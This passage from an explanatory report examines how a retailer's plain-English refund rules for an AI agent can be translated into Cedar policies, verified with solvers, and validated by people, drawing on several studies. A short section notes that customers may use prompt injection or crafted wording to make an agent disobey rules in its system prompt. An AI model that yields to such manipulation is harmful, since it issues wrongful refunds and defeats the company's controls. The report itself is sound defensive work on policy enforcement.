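Training on similar examples helped, and feedback helped more. Zhou and colleagues trained two much smaller models on several thousand requirements with verified policies, and these got 46.9% and 48.0% of the test policies right. Partway through its training, the larger model scored 46.4%. Its score rose to 50.4% when the researchers told it only that its policy was wrong and let it try again, and to 73.6% when they showed it which checks the policy had failed, with example requests where available. However, this feedback requires somebody to have already stated what the policy should do, in a form precise enough for a solver.

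The most encouraging result for a company came from a test on a single imaginary organisation, whose schema and six possible actions stayed the same while its rules changed from case to case. Training the smaller model on 1,024 of the organisation's cases raised its accuracy on 256 new cases from 7.8% to 94.9%. A retailer with a fixed set of tools is in a similar position, but it would need about a thousand correct examples to train on, and its new rules would have to resemble the old ones.

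More precise wording also helped, at least with an older model. For *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025), Vatsa, Patel and Eiers collected 47 cloud policies, mostly from user forums, and had a software engineer describe each one in loose English. GPT-4 then wrote a policy from each description. Most of these policies allowed some requests that the original denied and denied others that it allowed. When the engineer instead used short structured lines, such as one stating that the user alice may read a named folder, most of the results were more precise. But writing such lines already involves much of the work of translating plain English into rules.

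Vatsa and colleagues also tried replacing the description with a list of requests and the right decision for each, which a compliance officer could easily provide. GPT-4's policies gave the right decision on 83.8% of the listed requests. But the right decision was usually to allow the request, so a policy that allowed everything would probably have scored about as well.

The four studies measured different things, so their percentages can't be ranked.

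| Study | Source of the English | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose2Policy | Existing collection of access rules | Passing tests that the tool generated | 82.2% and 98.9% of valid policies |
| Structured Decomposition | Complete statements from the same collection | Valid code that passed a style check and generated tests | 50.3%, or 15.3% with a single prompt |
| RAISE | GPT-5.5 | Passing every check by a solver | 33.6% and 30.7% for two leading models |
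| Vatsa and colleagues | A software engineer | Allowing exactly the same requests as the original policy | Most policies from loose English failed |

The stricter definitions are closer to what the retailer needs. But even an exact match shows only that the translation agrees with a reference policy, and the compliance officer would have no reference policy to compare it with.

### Plain English in AgentCore

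AgentCore's translator is for technical and non-technical users, according to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*. It produces drafts that AWS deletes after seven days, so someone has to review them and turn them into policies before then.

For rules in Cedar, a language model writes a draft and other software checks it against the schema. An automated analysis then looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or have conditions that no request could meet. Any problems go back to the model. AWS says this loop makes the translations significantly more accurate, but it doesn't give a figure. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* gives a figure of "up to 99%", but for a different product, which checks a model's answers, and only for unambiguous translations.

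The checks on drafts can't detect a missing prohibition. If the translator left out the officer's third sentence, Rules 1 and 2 would still pass, because neither allows everything and their conditions can be met.

The translator can also write Dogwood rules about earlier events. According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the translator splits a document into single rules, sets aside any that the engine can't enforce, and translates the rest. It then checks the results with Dogwood's own tools and retries any that fail, up to a limit.

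Setting aside rules that Dogwood can't enforce is valuable. One of AWS's examples is a daily limit on a customer's transfers across several sessions. A translator that tried to translate it anyway could produce a valid rule that enforced a weaker limit, and the author might never notice. If the translator sets such rules aside, an officer who asks for a monthly refund limit learns immediately that it has to be enforced somewhere else.

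The translator still has to interpret the rules it accepts. In another example, a bank limits the total that its agent may transfer in 12 hours, but it is unclear from the rule whether failed transfers count. The translator counted every request, which AWS considers the safer reading for a limit. AWS advises authors to specify whether they mean attempts or completed actions, over what period, for whom, and whether a total exactly equal to the limit is allowed. A good form would require the officer to answer these questions, but someone writing freely can skip them without realising it.

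Even a carefully worded rule may not be translated accurately. AWS gives the example of a rule that the agent may attempt no more than three refunds on an account within an hour, and explains that refunds the engine denied count as attempts. But AWS's documentation classes a denied call as an error event, and the translated rule counts only request events. Suppose the agent issues three refunds on an account at 1:00, the engine blocks three more at 1:30, and the agent tries again at 2:10. The engine will deny the last request if blocked attempts count, because there were three in the past hour, but will allow it if they don't. A domain expert couldn't tell from the English which would happen, and an engineer would probably have to test it.

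### Translating one sentence at a time

Splitting a document into separate rules can also change its meaning. In AWS's examples, sentences that grant an ability become `permit` rules, and sentences that set a limit become `forbid` rules. The translator turned a requirement that a supervisor approve refunds above $500 into a rule that forbids such refunds unless an approval is on record. This works for AWS's imaginary bank because another rule permits refunds of up to $2,500.

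Translating the retailer's sentences one at a time would produce rules that block refunds the retailer meant to allow. "The agent may refund up to $200" would become a `permit` rule, and "a larger refund needs a manager's approval" would become a `forbid` rule with an exception for approved refunds. Each rule closely follows its sentence, but an exception to a prohibition doesn't grant permission, so the engine would block a $450 refund even if a manager had approved it.

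The officer could avoid this by writing "the agent may refund any amount that a manager has approved", which grants an ability. But to know that this wording is better, the officer would need to understand how the engine combines rules, which plain English was supposed to make unnecessary. The translator could instead process the whole document at once and test the combined policy on cases such as an approved $450 refund.

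### Whose English did the studies test?

Compliance staff did not write the rules for an agent in any of these evaluations. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to write like a domain expert in plain business English, but they also gave it a structured list of the roles, fields and conditions to include. It had to reject any scenario that needed a field not on the list, so every test requirement came with a schema that could express it. By contrast, the retailer's schema originally lacked two fields its policy needed.

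Real statements are messier. The professors who discussed their hiring software said things like "treat X the same as Y", or wanted staff to have whatever access a task required. Prose2Policy would probably reject the second kind because it names no specific action. A translator more willing to guess might give the staff access to everything. The professors had not yet decided what they wanted, so neither result would be a translation error in the usual sense. A translator that asked follow-up questions might do better, but the models in these studies had to produce a policy from the text they received.

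The studies may also make translation look harder than it would be at the retailer. Many of Zhou and colleagues' scenarios combine several restrictions and exceptions, while the officer's policy has three short sentences. But Zhou and colleagues left out every rule that depends on a history of earlier actions, so their results don't cover a total such as the revised Rule 1, where people had so many difficulties.

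None of the four studies gave the same requirements to human engineers. A score of about 30% would be unacceptable for a policy that handled money without review. But an engineer working from the officer's email might also misread an exception, and these results don't show whether engineers would do so more or less often.

### Leaving the rules in English

The retailer could avoid translation by putting the officer's sentences in the agent's system prompt. It wouldn't have to extend a schema, and the agent could apply vague rules sensibly in unforeseen cases. But prompt injection or a simple mistake can lead the agent to disobey, and AWS doesn't report how often either happens.

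The two approaches fail in different ways, and a simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the agent receives N requests for refunds to suspect accounts, all of which Rule 1 would otherwise permit. Let q be the probability that the agent obeys the written instruction each time, and e the probability that a translator omits the prohibition. The expected number of wrongful refunds is

N(1 − q) with the written instruction, and Ne with the translated rule.

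If N is 200, q is 99% and e is 1%, both approaches average two wrongful refunds per retailer. But the written instruction would lead to about two at nearly every retailer that used it, while translation would lead to none at 99 retailers out of 100 and all 200 at the other one.

The translated rule is easier to test than the agent. If the prohibition is missing, a single request for a $150 refund to a suspect account will reveal the omission, because the engine gives the same answer every time. If an agent lapses once in 100 requests, the retailer would need about 300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a lapse. The agent's reliability can also change when the retailer switches to a new model. And customers who want to cheat will look for wording that makes the agent fail, so ordinary tests may underestimate how often it will lapse.

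The retailer can put the same sentence in both the system prompt and the policy engine. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the expected number of wrongful refunds would fall to Ne(1 − q), or 0.02 in this example. They would not be independent if the sentence was unclear, since the agent and the translator could misread it in the same way.

Some rules can only be given to an agent as instructions. For example, AWS's translator sets aside the rule that agents should act in the customer's best financial interest. The rule contains no condition that an engine could check against a tool call, and AWS recommends putting it in the agent's instructions, evaluations and training.

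## What can automated analysis prove about a policy?

Zhou and colleagues graded translated policies with a solver, which covers every possible request. A company can analyze its own policy the same way if someone states what the policy is supposed to do.

### A policy as a set of requests

Two policies can differ in wording and number of rules but have the same effect, so analysis software compares what they permit. Let R be the set of all requests that the schema can express. The meaning of a policy is the set A of requests in R that it permits.

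The software can then answer three kinds of question:

- **Emptiness, A = ∅.** Does the policy permit nothing at all?
- **Inclusion, A₁ ⊆ A₂.** Does the second policy permit everything that the first one does?
- **Equivalence, A₁ = A₂.** Do the two policies permit exactly the same requests?

All three can be checked by testing whether a set of requests is empty. The inclusion A₁ ⊆ A₂ holds when A₁ \ A₂, the set of requests that only the first policy permits, is empty. Otherwise, any request in that set is a counterexample to the inclusion. Equivalence is inclusion in both directions.

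A property is a requirement stated precisely enough to check in this way. "No refund to an account under fraud review" becomes the property that A contains no request in which the account is under fraud review.

### Covering every request

The software first translates the policy into a formula. Let a be the amount, and let m and f stand for "a manager has approved" and "the account is under fraud review". The retailer's original three rules permit a refund when

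(a ≤ 200 ∨ m) ∧ ¬f

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

A solver then searches for values that make a formula true. It treats each comparison, such as a ≤ 200, as a statement that is either true or false, and looks for a combination that satisfies the whole formula. It also checks that some number fits the combination, since an amount can't be both below 200 and above 500. To check the fraud property, the solver looks for a permitted request in which f is true:

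(a ≤ 200 ∨ m) ∧ ¬f ∧ f

No values satisfy this, because f would have to be both true and false. The conclusion holds for every amount, even though the solver didn't test specific amounts.

Tests cover only the requests that a person or program picks. In the AWS example, the requirement was "$500 or less" but the code checked for `amount < 500`. If the tests use random whole-dollar amounts from $1 to $1,000, only $500 exposes the error, and 100 tests have about a 10% chance of including it. A solver that checks whether the policy permits every refund up to and including $500 returns the $500 refund as a counterexample.

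### A misplaced fraud exception

Suppose the person writing the retailer's policy leaves out Rule 3 and attaches the fraud exception to the rule for small refunds:

```
// Rule 1: refunds up to $200, except for accounts under fraud review
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 }
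unless { context.input.underFraudReview };

// Rule 2: any refund that a manager has approved
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
)
when { context.input.managerApproved };
```

An obvious test is to request $150 for an account under review. The engine denies it, so the policy seems to work. The solver instead looks for any values that satisfy

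((a ≤ 200 ∧ ¬f) ∨ m) ∧ f

1. The last part requires f to be true.
2. The part about small refunds requires f to be false, so it can't help.
3. That leaves m, so a manager must have approved the refund.
4. Nothing restricts the amount, so the solver can choose any number, such as 350.

The counterexample is an approved $350 refund to an account under fraud review. A tester could also have found this error, but only by thinking to combine an approval with a fraud review.

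The author can repair the policy by adding the same exception to Rule 2. The solver then finds no counterexample, and an equivalence check shows that the repaired policy permits exactly the same refunds as the original three rules. But a policy that denied every refund would also satisfy the fraud property, so the author needs a second property that states what the agent must be able to do. For example, it could require the policy to permit every refund of $200 or less to an account that is not under review.

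Repairing the policy makes sense only if the property is correct. The officer might decide from the $350 refund that a manager should be able to overrule a fraud review. Verification means checking a policy against a stated property, while validation means checking the policy or the property against what the author meant. A solver can do only verification, though its counterexamples can help a person with validation.

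### Writing the property down

Somebody has to state the property in a form the solver can use. Amazon made this easier for users of its cloud with Zelkova, a tool that checks who can reach files, message queues and other resources. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, explain that users write properties in the policy language itself. A property is simply another policy that sets an upper or lower bound. For the retailer, the upper bound could be this one rule:

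```
// Upper bound: never refund an account under fraud review
permit (principal, action, resource)
unless { context.input.underFraudReview };
```

This rule permits refunds of any size, so nobody would deploy it. We use it only for comparison with the retailer's policy. If U is the set of requests the rule permits, the retailer's policy has the fraud property when A ⊆ U.

Anyone who can write a bound can also write a policy, so this method still requires code. But a bound can be much shorter than the policy it checks. If the retailer's policy grew to 79 rules, the fraud bound would still be one rule, which is far easier for a person to check than 79.

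Zelkova also comes with properties that users don't have to write themselves, such as whether strangers can read a storage folder. One of its checks covers message queues. In an example from Backes and colleagues, a rule seems to accept messages from only one named source. But a single extra term in the condition makes the rule check the source only if the request names one. Anybody can get past the check by leaving the source out, so Zelkova correctly reports the queue as open to the world.

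These checks are fast enough to run constantly. Amazon's services used Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day, and it answered 99% of a sample of one million questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" when it can't handle part of a policy or runs out of time. At the time of the paper, it could report that a policy was too permissive but did not show users an example request that proved it. Backes and colleagues planned to add such examples.

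A ready-made check needs a definition of the mistake that suits every customer. Amazon has one for public access. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that the definition had to work without any information from the customer, so that people could turn the protection on with one click. The check extracts the accounts, networks and users that a policy trusts, and treats access by anyone outside that small group as public. No such definition exists for a wrongful refund, because one retailer may consider a refund fraudulent when another would grant it as a goodwill gesture.

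Another Amazon service, IAM Access Analyzer, finds who has access and asks customers which access they intended, instead of requiring them to write properties first. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* argues for this approach because few customers have the skill to write properties. A similar tool for agents could tell the retailer's officer that an approved refund can go to an account under fraud review, and ask whether that is right. The officer would need to recognise a wrong outcome but would not need to know a formal language.

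### Comparing a policy with its earlier version

People can also check a change to a policy without stating any property. Fisler and Krishnamurthi, who interviewed the professors about their hiring software, had earlier helped build Margrave, a tool that lists every kind of request that gets a different decision under the new policy. This is called change-impact analysis. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes a hypothetical company that finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly changes the policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else has changed.

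Their main example is a university grading policy. Students receive final grades, and only faculty may assign them. The university then adds teaching assistants, and a careless author gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave caught the error in two ways:

- **With a property.** The researchers had stated that no student may assign final grades. Margrave returned a counterexample, a student who is a teaching assistant but not a member of faculty.
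- **Without one.** Margrave compared the old and new policies and found eight kinds of request that the new one permits and the old one didn't. Four involved final grades, which adding assistants should not have affected.

The second method requires less work from the author beforehand but more afterwards, because somebody has to read the list and notice that four of the eight entries are wrong. Margrave printed each entry as a row of ones and zeros, which Fisler and colleagues admit was not ready for end users. The method also misses any error that was already in the old policy.

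Some results also depend on facts that only people in the organisation can supply, such as which combinations of roles people actually hold. Margrave at first reported that a student could assign final grades, because nothing prevented one person from being both a student and a faculty member. The researchers added an assumption that nobody holds both roles. They later let relatives of faculty take courses, and Margrave found that a professor married to another professor could then both assign and receive final grades.

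For the retailer, change-impact analysis would suit the hasty repair in which an engineer raises the limit in Rule 1 from $200 to $500. The newly permitted requests are

A_new \ A_old = those with 200 < a ≤ 500, ¬m and ¬f

An officer who saw this described in plain words before the change took effect could stop it.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source toolkit that makes this kind of comparison for Cedar policies. It classifies a new policy as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each permits something the other doesn't. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing site lets people see their own photos and any public image. An engineer splits this long rule into three short ones, including one that forbids access to private photos. The new version looks equivalent but is less permissive, because owners can no longer see their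 own private photos.

The toolkit's results are unusually trustworthy because AWS used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that the translation into formulas is correct. If the analysis reports that a policy has a property, the property holds for every request, and if it reports a violation, a violating request exists. But the comparison the toolkit prints shows only the action and the verdict, such as "More permissive". The retailer's officer would learn that the refund rules had become looser, but not by how much or for whom.

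A newer AWS service, Greenlight, shows more detail. According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), a language model drafts an agent's policy from a company's procedures and records. Automated analysis then flags conflicting rules and ways for the agent to reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can see which scenarios and which past tool calls it would block. This helps the team avoid rules that are too strict. To catch rules that are too permissive, the team would need to see what a change newly allows. Past calls are a limited guide to that because they don't include frauds that nobody has tried yet. The service is still in preview, and early customers such as Delta Air Lines have described only plans for using it.

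### Checks that apply to any policy

Some rules are almost certainly mistakes whatever the author wanted. Cedar Analysis looks for several kinds, which at the retailer might look like this:

| Finding | Example |
|---|---|
| A rule that can never apply | A refund is permitted if the customer's tier is both gold and platinum |
| A rule that allows everything | A discount is permitted on orders of 100 or more items, or fewer than 100 |
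| A `permit` that adds nothing | A separate rule permits refunds up to $100, which Rule 1 already covers |
| A `permit` that a `forbid` cancels | A new rule permits refunds to accounts under review that the fraud team has cleared, but Rule 3 still forbids them |
| An action that nobody can perform | The rules together deny every refund |

The first two examples come from AWS, which explains that the author mistakenly wrote "and" instead of "or" in the first. The fourth is the mistake with the $80 kettle, which the officer would otherwise discover only when the customer complained.

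AgentCore checks each draft rule and also runs this analysis on the whole policy when someone attaches it to a gateway. By default, it rejects a policy with any findings and describes the problem, but authors can choose a setting that accepts the policy anyway. A finding can reflect a deliberate choice rather than an error. For example, a rule that forbids every refund during an emergency is meant to cancel every `permit`.

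The policy's author only has to read the findings from these checks. But the policy with the misplaced fraud exception would pass every check, and a policy with a missing prohibition can too. The solver can find the $350 refund only if it is given the rule that suspect accounts must not be paid.

### How AutoCedar builds the property

In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) try to get that knowledge from a written document without anyone writing a formal property. Their system, AutoCedar, uses a language model to break the document into small statements. A reviewer, either a person or another language model, then approves or rejects each one.

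In their example, a musician shares a new album through a web app. Band members may download its tracks, and the producer may also download them. Nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans may stream a track after its release, and the app denies everything else. AutoCedar works through the document in six steps:

1. **Choose the vocabulary.** The model proposes the parts of a schema one at a time, such as "each album has a band". The reviewer approves each part.
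2. **Map the sentences.** The model records which requests each sentence affects. "The producer may also download any track" could add a second way to qualify, or it could mean that only a band member who is also the producer qualifies. The map has to choose one. It also records that the embargo applies to both band members and the producer.
3. **Ask about gaps.** If the document doesn't indicate whether it lists every way to get permission, AutoCedar asks the reviewer. For the retailer, the question would be whether the officer has described every refund the agent may make.
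4. **Approve the conditions.** The model translates each condition into a few words of Cedar, and software rejects any that no request or every request would meet. The reviewer sees the rest in plain English beside the original sentence.
5. **Calculate the limits.** AutoCedar combines the approved conditions into floors, which the policy must allow, and ceilings, which it must not exceed. Nobody can change them while the model writes the policy.
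6. **Write and repair.** The model writes a policy and a solver compares it with the floors and ceilings. If a check fails, the model receives the counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy, then tries again, up to 20 times by default.

Let L be all the requests that the floors include, and U all those that the ceilings allow. For each kind of request, such as downloads, the finished policy must satisfy

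L ⊆ A ⊆ U

If the reviewer confirms in step 3 that the list is complete, L and U are the same and only one set of permissions is acceptable. Otherwise, the requests between L and U are undecided, and the policy may allow or deny them.

To demonstrate a repair, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy. The solver found that the producer could now download a track under embargo, and AutoCedar prepared an instruction to tighten the policy. In a real run on requirements for conference software, the first policy was too strict and stopped reviewers from reading reviews they had submitted. AutoCedar prompted the model to loosen it, and the second policy passed all 79 checks.

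The second step could have prevented the retailer's misplaced exception by forcing a choice between applying the fraud review to small refunds and applying it to all refunds. If a condition needs a field that the schema lacks, such as `managerApproved`, AutoCedar's model also proposes one for approval, but an engineer still has to connect it to a reliable source.

When a requirement turns out to be wrong, only the statements that depend on it need to be reviewed again. If the musician decides that "the producer" means this album's producer, not just any producer, the conditions for band members and fans stay approved.

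Most of the difficulty is in the first five steps. Vatsa and colleagues point out that joining the floors AutoCedar calculates would produce a policy that passes every check. The final search matters more when someone else has supplied the limits.

### How often the result was right

Vatsa and colleagues tested that search on CedarBench, their collection of 221 tasks, each with a schema and a full set of limits. AutoCedar produced a passing policy for every task with both models they tried, in fewer than three attempts on average and for less than five cents. On 100 of the tasks, a model given only the schema and the English description passed 85. Repeated attempts with the solver's ordinary error reports raised this to 94, and AutoCedar's more specific instructions raised it to 100. These results show that a model can write a policy that meets precise limits, but not that AutoCedar can work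 out the right limits from English.

A second experiment covered both stages. The researchers built 200 reference policies from rules for 43 kinds of application, and a language model described each one in English. Given the descriptions and the correct schema, AutoCedar wrote one set of policies and the same model wrote another by translating directly. A policy counted as right only if it permitted exactly the same requests as the reference. AutoCedar got 178 right (89%) and direct translation got 132 (66%).

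AutoCedar finished 197 policies, and the solver proved that every one of them met its own limits. Nineteen were still wrong because their limits were wrong. In 17 of the 19, a floor included requests that the reference policy denied, so the solver would have rejected a policy that correctly blocked them. About one in ten policies with a proof therefore differed from its reference policy, usually by allowing too much. Vatsa and colleagues also acknowledge that the descriptions were clearer than real requirements tend to be.

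The third experiment used existing requirements documents for course registration, conference reviewing and healthcare software, and each method also had to write its own schema. The researchers took 316 requests with known answers from another team's annotations. They checked whether each schema could express each request and whether the policy then decided it correctly.

| Document | Requests | Direct: expressible | Direct: correct | AutoCedar: expressible | AutoCedar: correct |
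|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course registration | 67 | 47 | 42 | 58 | 58 |
| Conference reviewing | 41 | 17 | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| Healthcare | 208 | 189 | 51 | 181 | 179 |
| **Total** | **316** | **253** | **109** | **270** | **268** |

AutoCedar decided 85% of all requests correctly, compared with 34% for direct translation. The healthcare document accounts for most of the gap. Direct translation used such broad categories there that its schema could express nearly every request but could not distinguish those to allow from those to deny. On the other two documents combined, AutoCedar decided 82% correctly and direct translation 54%. Nearly all of AutoCedar's failures were requests its schema could not express, some of which describe workflow steps rather than permissions.

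A language model was the reviewer in the album example, and Vatsa and colleagues have not evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers. They showed 14 people excerpts from finished policies without revealing which method had produced them. In 82 of 98 answers, participants judged that AutoCedar's excerpt handled a given request better. But they were comparing finished code, not approving the small statements that everything else depends on, and nobody yet knows how many wrong statements a compliance officer would approve.

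### Requests that the analysis cannot describe

Solvers can give definite answers about Cedar policies because the language has no loops and no memory of earlier requests. Comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, which means that a procedure exists that always reaches a correct answer. No such procedure can exist for policies written in a general programming language. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives this kind of reliability as a reason NVIDIA chose Cedar for OpenShell, its software for confining agents.

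Automated reasoning about Cedar relies on its lack of memory, as InfoQ notes, so R contains only single requests. A solver can prove that the retailer's agent never makes a single unapproved refund above $200, but that proof still holds if a customer collects $450 in three payments. Proving something about a Dogwood rule would require describing every possible history, including when sessions reset.

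A faulty schema is harder to notice. In the album example, the model could have given each user a role, such as "band member", and translated the sentence about band members as

```
principal.role == "band member"
```

This version matches the English almost word for word, and a reviewer would probably approve it, but it lets a member of any band download the album. In the actual run, the model recorded which band made each album and who belongs to that band, so only the album's own musicians could download it. If the reviewer had accepted the first version, no later check could have found the mistake. The solver searches every request that the schema can express, but in the first version's schema no request indicates which band a person belongs to, so the unwanted download and the intended one are the same request.

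The retailer's own schema has this weakness. The field `managerApproved` is true or false and doesn't record what the manager approved. A solver can prove that every refund above $200 has an approval. But if the approval system sets the field to true whenever a manager has approved anything for that customer, approval of a $210 refund on order 16 could release $2,000 on order 17. The solver would not report this as a counterexample. The officer could find the problem by asking exactly what the manager approved, but an officer who reviews only the rules has no reason to ask what a field means.

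## Can people tell whether a policy says what they meant?

Someone who knows how the retailer's approvals work has to notice that the field `managerApproved` is too vague, because a solver cannot detect this. Every method described so far relies on such a person at some point, whether to approve AutoCedar's small statements or to review a draft from AgentCore. Checking that a policy says what was meant is called validation, and experiments suggest that people are bad at it when they can see only the rules.

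### Judging the rules for a robot

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules for a simulated robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The robot had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into its opponents, who stood still. The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for what must be true and when. The robot could take any route that obeyed the rules, so the rules were valid only if every such route won the game.

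The task resembles checking a policy. Rules that allow a losing route are like a policy that allows a wrongful refund, and rules that no route can obey are like a policy that blocks everything. Each participant judged 30 cases, choosing from three answers: the rules are valid, no route obeys them, or a route can obey them and still lose.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the cases were valid.

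People also leaned towards approval. They judged valid rules correctly significantly more often than not, but misjudged rules that allowed a losing route significantly more often than not. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning route. A compliance officer would make the same mistake by approving a policy after testing only an ordinary $150 refund and seeing it succeed.

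Thirteen of the participants were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. Familiarity correlated with slightly higher accuracy (0.28), but this group was very confident, and just as confident when wrong as when right. This is another reason to be cautious about the sketching study by Monteiro and Das, whose participants rated their confidence in their policies at 4.57 out of 5.

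Participants saw the rules as a formula, as English text with one condition per line, or as a decision tree. They tended to prefer the English text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. The English text replaced each symbol with words, but readers still had to do the hard part of working out everything the rules allowed.

### Looking for a case that breaks the rules

In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better when they have to produce examples. Their 55 participants played a similar game with two possible answers, valid or invalid. One group just answered. The other two first had to draw routes that obeyed the rules, either three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, software checked whether each route obeyed the rules.

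Average accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The group that only answered scored 62%, the group that drew routes without feedback 66%, and the group that drew them with feedback 67%. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the rules, so people were often reasoning about behaviour the rules didn't allow.

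The two experiments had different numbers of answers, so their averages need adjusting before anyone compares them. One way is to ask how much of the distance from guessing to perfection people covered:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives 0.18 for the first experiment and 0.30 for the second. The second also left out eight people who had stopped trying, which probably raised its average. The second experiment did not reproduce the approval bias, since people were about as accurate on valid rules as on invalid ones, but Siu and colleagues found signs of the bias when they reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues' study of temporal logic. The bias is plausible but less certain than the general difficulty.

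Drawing three winning routes may have encouraged the wrong kind of search, because finding one losing route is enough to show that not every route wins. One participant used a better method, imagining a robot that was trying to get caught, which is how auditors think in their work. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people with that training, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. Neither experiment set out to recruit them, so the retailer's officer might do better than these participants.

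Refund rules are also easier in some respects. Cedar decides each refund separately, while a route can go wrong at any step, and the officer knows refunds far better than the participants knew a game they had just learned. But the participants had an exact definition of winning, while an officer may never have decided what should happen in an unusual case. Dogwood's rules about sequences of events are more like the robot's rules. The percentages are a good reason not to treat reading the rules as a sufficient check, though they don't estimate how often a compliance officer would approve a bad policy.

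Knowing the subject can even make a policy easier to misread. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which computer scientists with training in a formal notation fell back on everyday reasoning when the notation referred to real things. Similarly, an officer who reads `managerApproved` may think of the approval process they know rather than what the field records.

### Calculating what a policy allows

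The robot experiments left people to work out the consequences of the rules in their heads. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool, PolicySummarizer, that does this part for them. It takes a cloud policy and calculates a pattern that matches every file or folder the policy allows. The exact pattern can be unreadable, so a language model proposes a shorter one, and software compares the two. For a musician's policy about song files, this turned more than 4,000 characters into

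```
(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)
```

which means the MP3 files in one folder and the text files in another.

If X is the set that the exact pattern matches and Y the set that the short one matches, the software scores their similarity as

|X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

A score of 1 means they match the same things, at least up to the maximum length the software checks. If the score is below a threshold the user sets, the tool shows the exact pattern instead. Suppose a policy covers the files of 1,000 customers except one whose records are sealed. A summary that omitted the exception would still score 0.999. For important reviews, the researchers recommend requiring a score of exactly 1.

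Forty-one people with moderate AWS experience, including graduate students and software engineers, took part in a study of the tool. In the first task, a policy contained several narrow rules and one broad rule that opened every storage area. In the second, participants compared two policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same things.

| Question | Correct with policy text | Correct with the summary |
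|---|---|---|
| What does the policy allow? | 61.0% | 100% |
| Name something it allows outside the reports area | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| What did the change add? | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| What did the change remove? | 39.0% | 92.7% |

Average time fell from 147 to 108 seconds on the first task and from 186 to 106 on the second. Practice explains some of the improvement, because everyone worked with the policy text first and then answered the same questions about the same policies with the tool. To estimate how much, the researchers used the question about the reports area, where wrong answers fell from 12 to six. If practice alone halved the errors on every question, about 28 people would have answered the last question correctly the second time. Since 38 did, practice is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

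The study is weaker evidence about validation than these numbers make it seem. The right answer to both questions about the change was "nothing", so the study showed only that the summary stopped people from seeing differences that weren't there. The summary might also help them notice a harmful change, but the study didn't test that. It also asked participants what a policy allowed, but not whether that was what someone had wanted. A compliance officer could not read the musician's pattern. For engineers, though, the result agrees with the Expandable Grid experiments, in which people did much better on complex tasks when they could see effective permissions.

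### Back-translation

The officer would rather read English, and any language model can explain a policy in English, but the explanation may be unreliable. Vatsa and colleagues had several models explain 587 cloud policies and then predict whether each policy would allow or deny 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. The better models, which reason before answering, got only 59% to 68% right. The models' explanations were nevertheless consistent and fluent, so a reader could easily have thought the models understood the policies. The highest scorer, Grok 3, is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

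An explanation is also suspect if the model that wrote it knew what the rule was supposed to do. Back-translation tries to prevent this by keeping the requirement away from the model that writes the explanation:

1. The officer writes, "The agent may refund a customer's own orders up to $200."
2. A translator turns the sentence into a rule but leaves out the condition about whose order it is.
3. A second model sees only the rule and writes, "The agent may refund any order up to $200."
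4. The officer, or a third model, compares the two sentences and notices that "a customer's own" has disappeared.

If the second model had read the officer's sentence first, it might have repeated the words "a customer's own" even though the rule contains no such condition.

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested how much this separation helps. They collected 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal specification. Each pair described what a small program must do or stated a mathematical theorem, and some of the specifications did not match their requirements. In one pair, the requirement was to remove the first item from a list, but the specification described removing the last. The back-translation mentioned the last item, and the judge model caught the mismatch.

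Each method's score was the average of two rates, the share of correct specifications it accepted and the share of incorrect ones it rejected. A method that accepted everything would score 50%. Across four formal languages, a single model that saw both the requirement and the specification scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, while back-translation scored between 87.9% and 93.1%. Part of back-translation's lead came from extra guidance in the judge's instructions. When the single model received the same guidance, the lead shrank to between 4.2 and 6.0 percentage points.

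The share of incorrect specifications that were caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points when the model that wrote the English explanation could see the requirement. This is the best evidence here that an explanation can shift towards what its writer expects, although it comes from models, not human readers.

A retailer has two reasons to be cautious about adopting the method. First, most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, and for one language, Lean, the share of incorrect specifications caught fell from 95.9% with the well-instructed single model to 88.4%. For a policy that controls money, missing an error is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Second, when the strongest judge tested was also given the specification, back-translation changed the score by less than a point, so its benefit may disappear as models improve. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier study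 of mathematical statements in which back-translation did worse than a direct comparison.

### Sending a few sentences to a person

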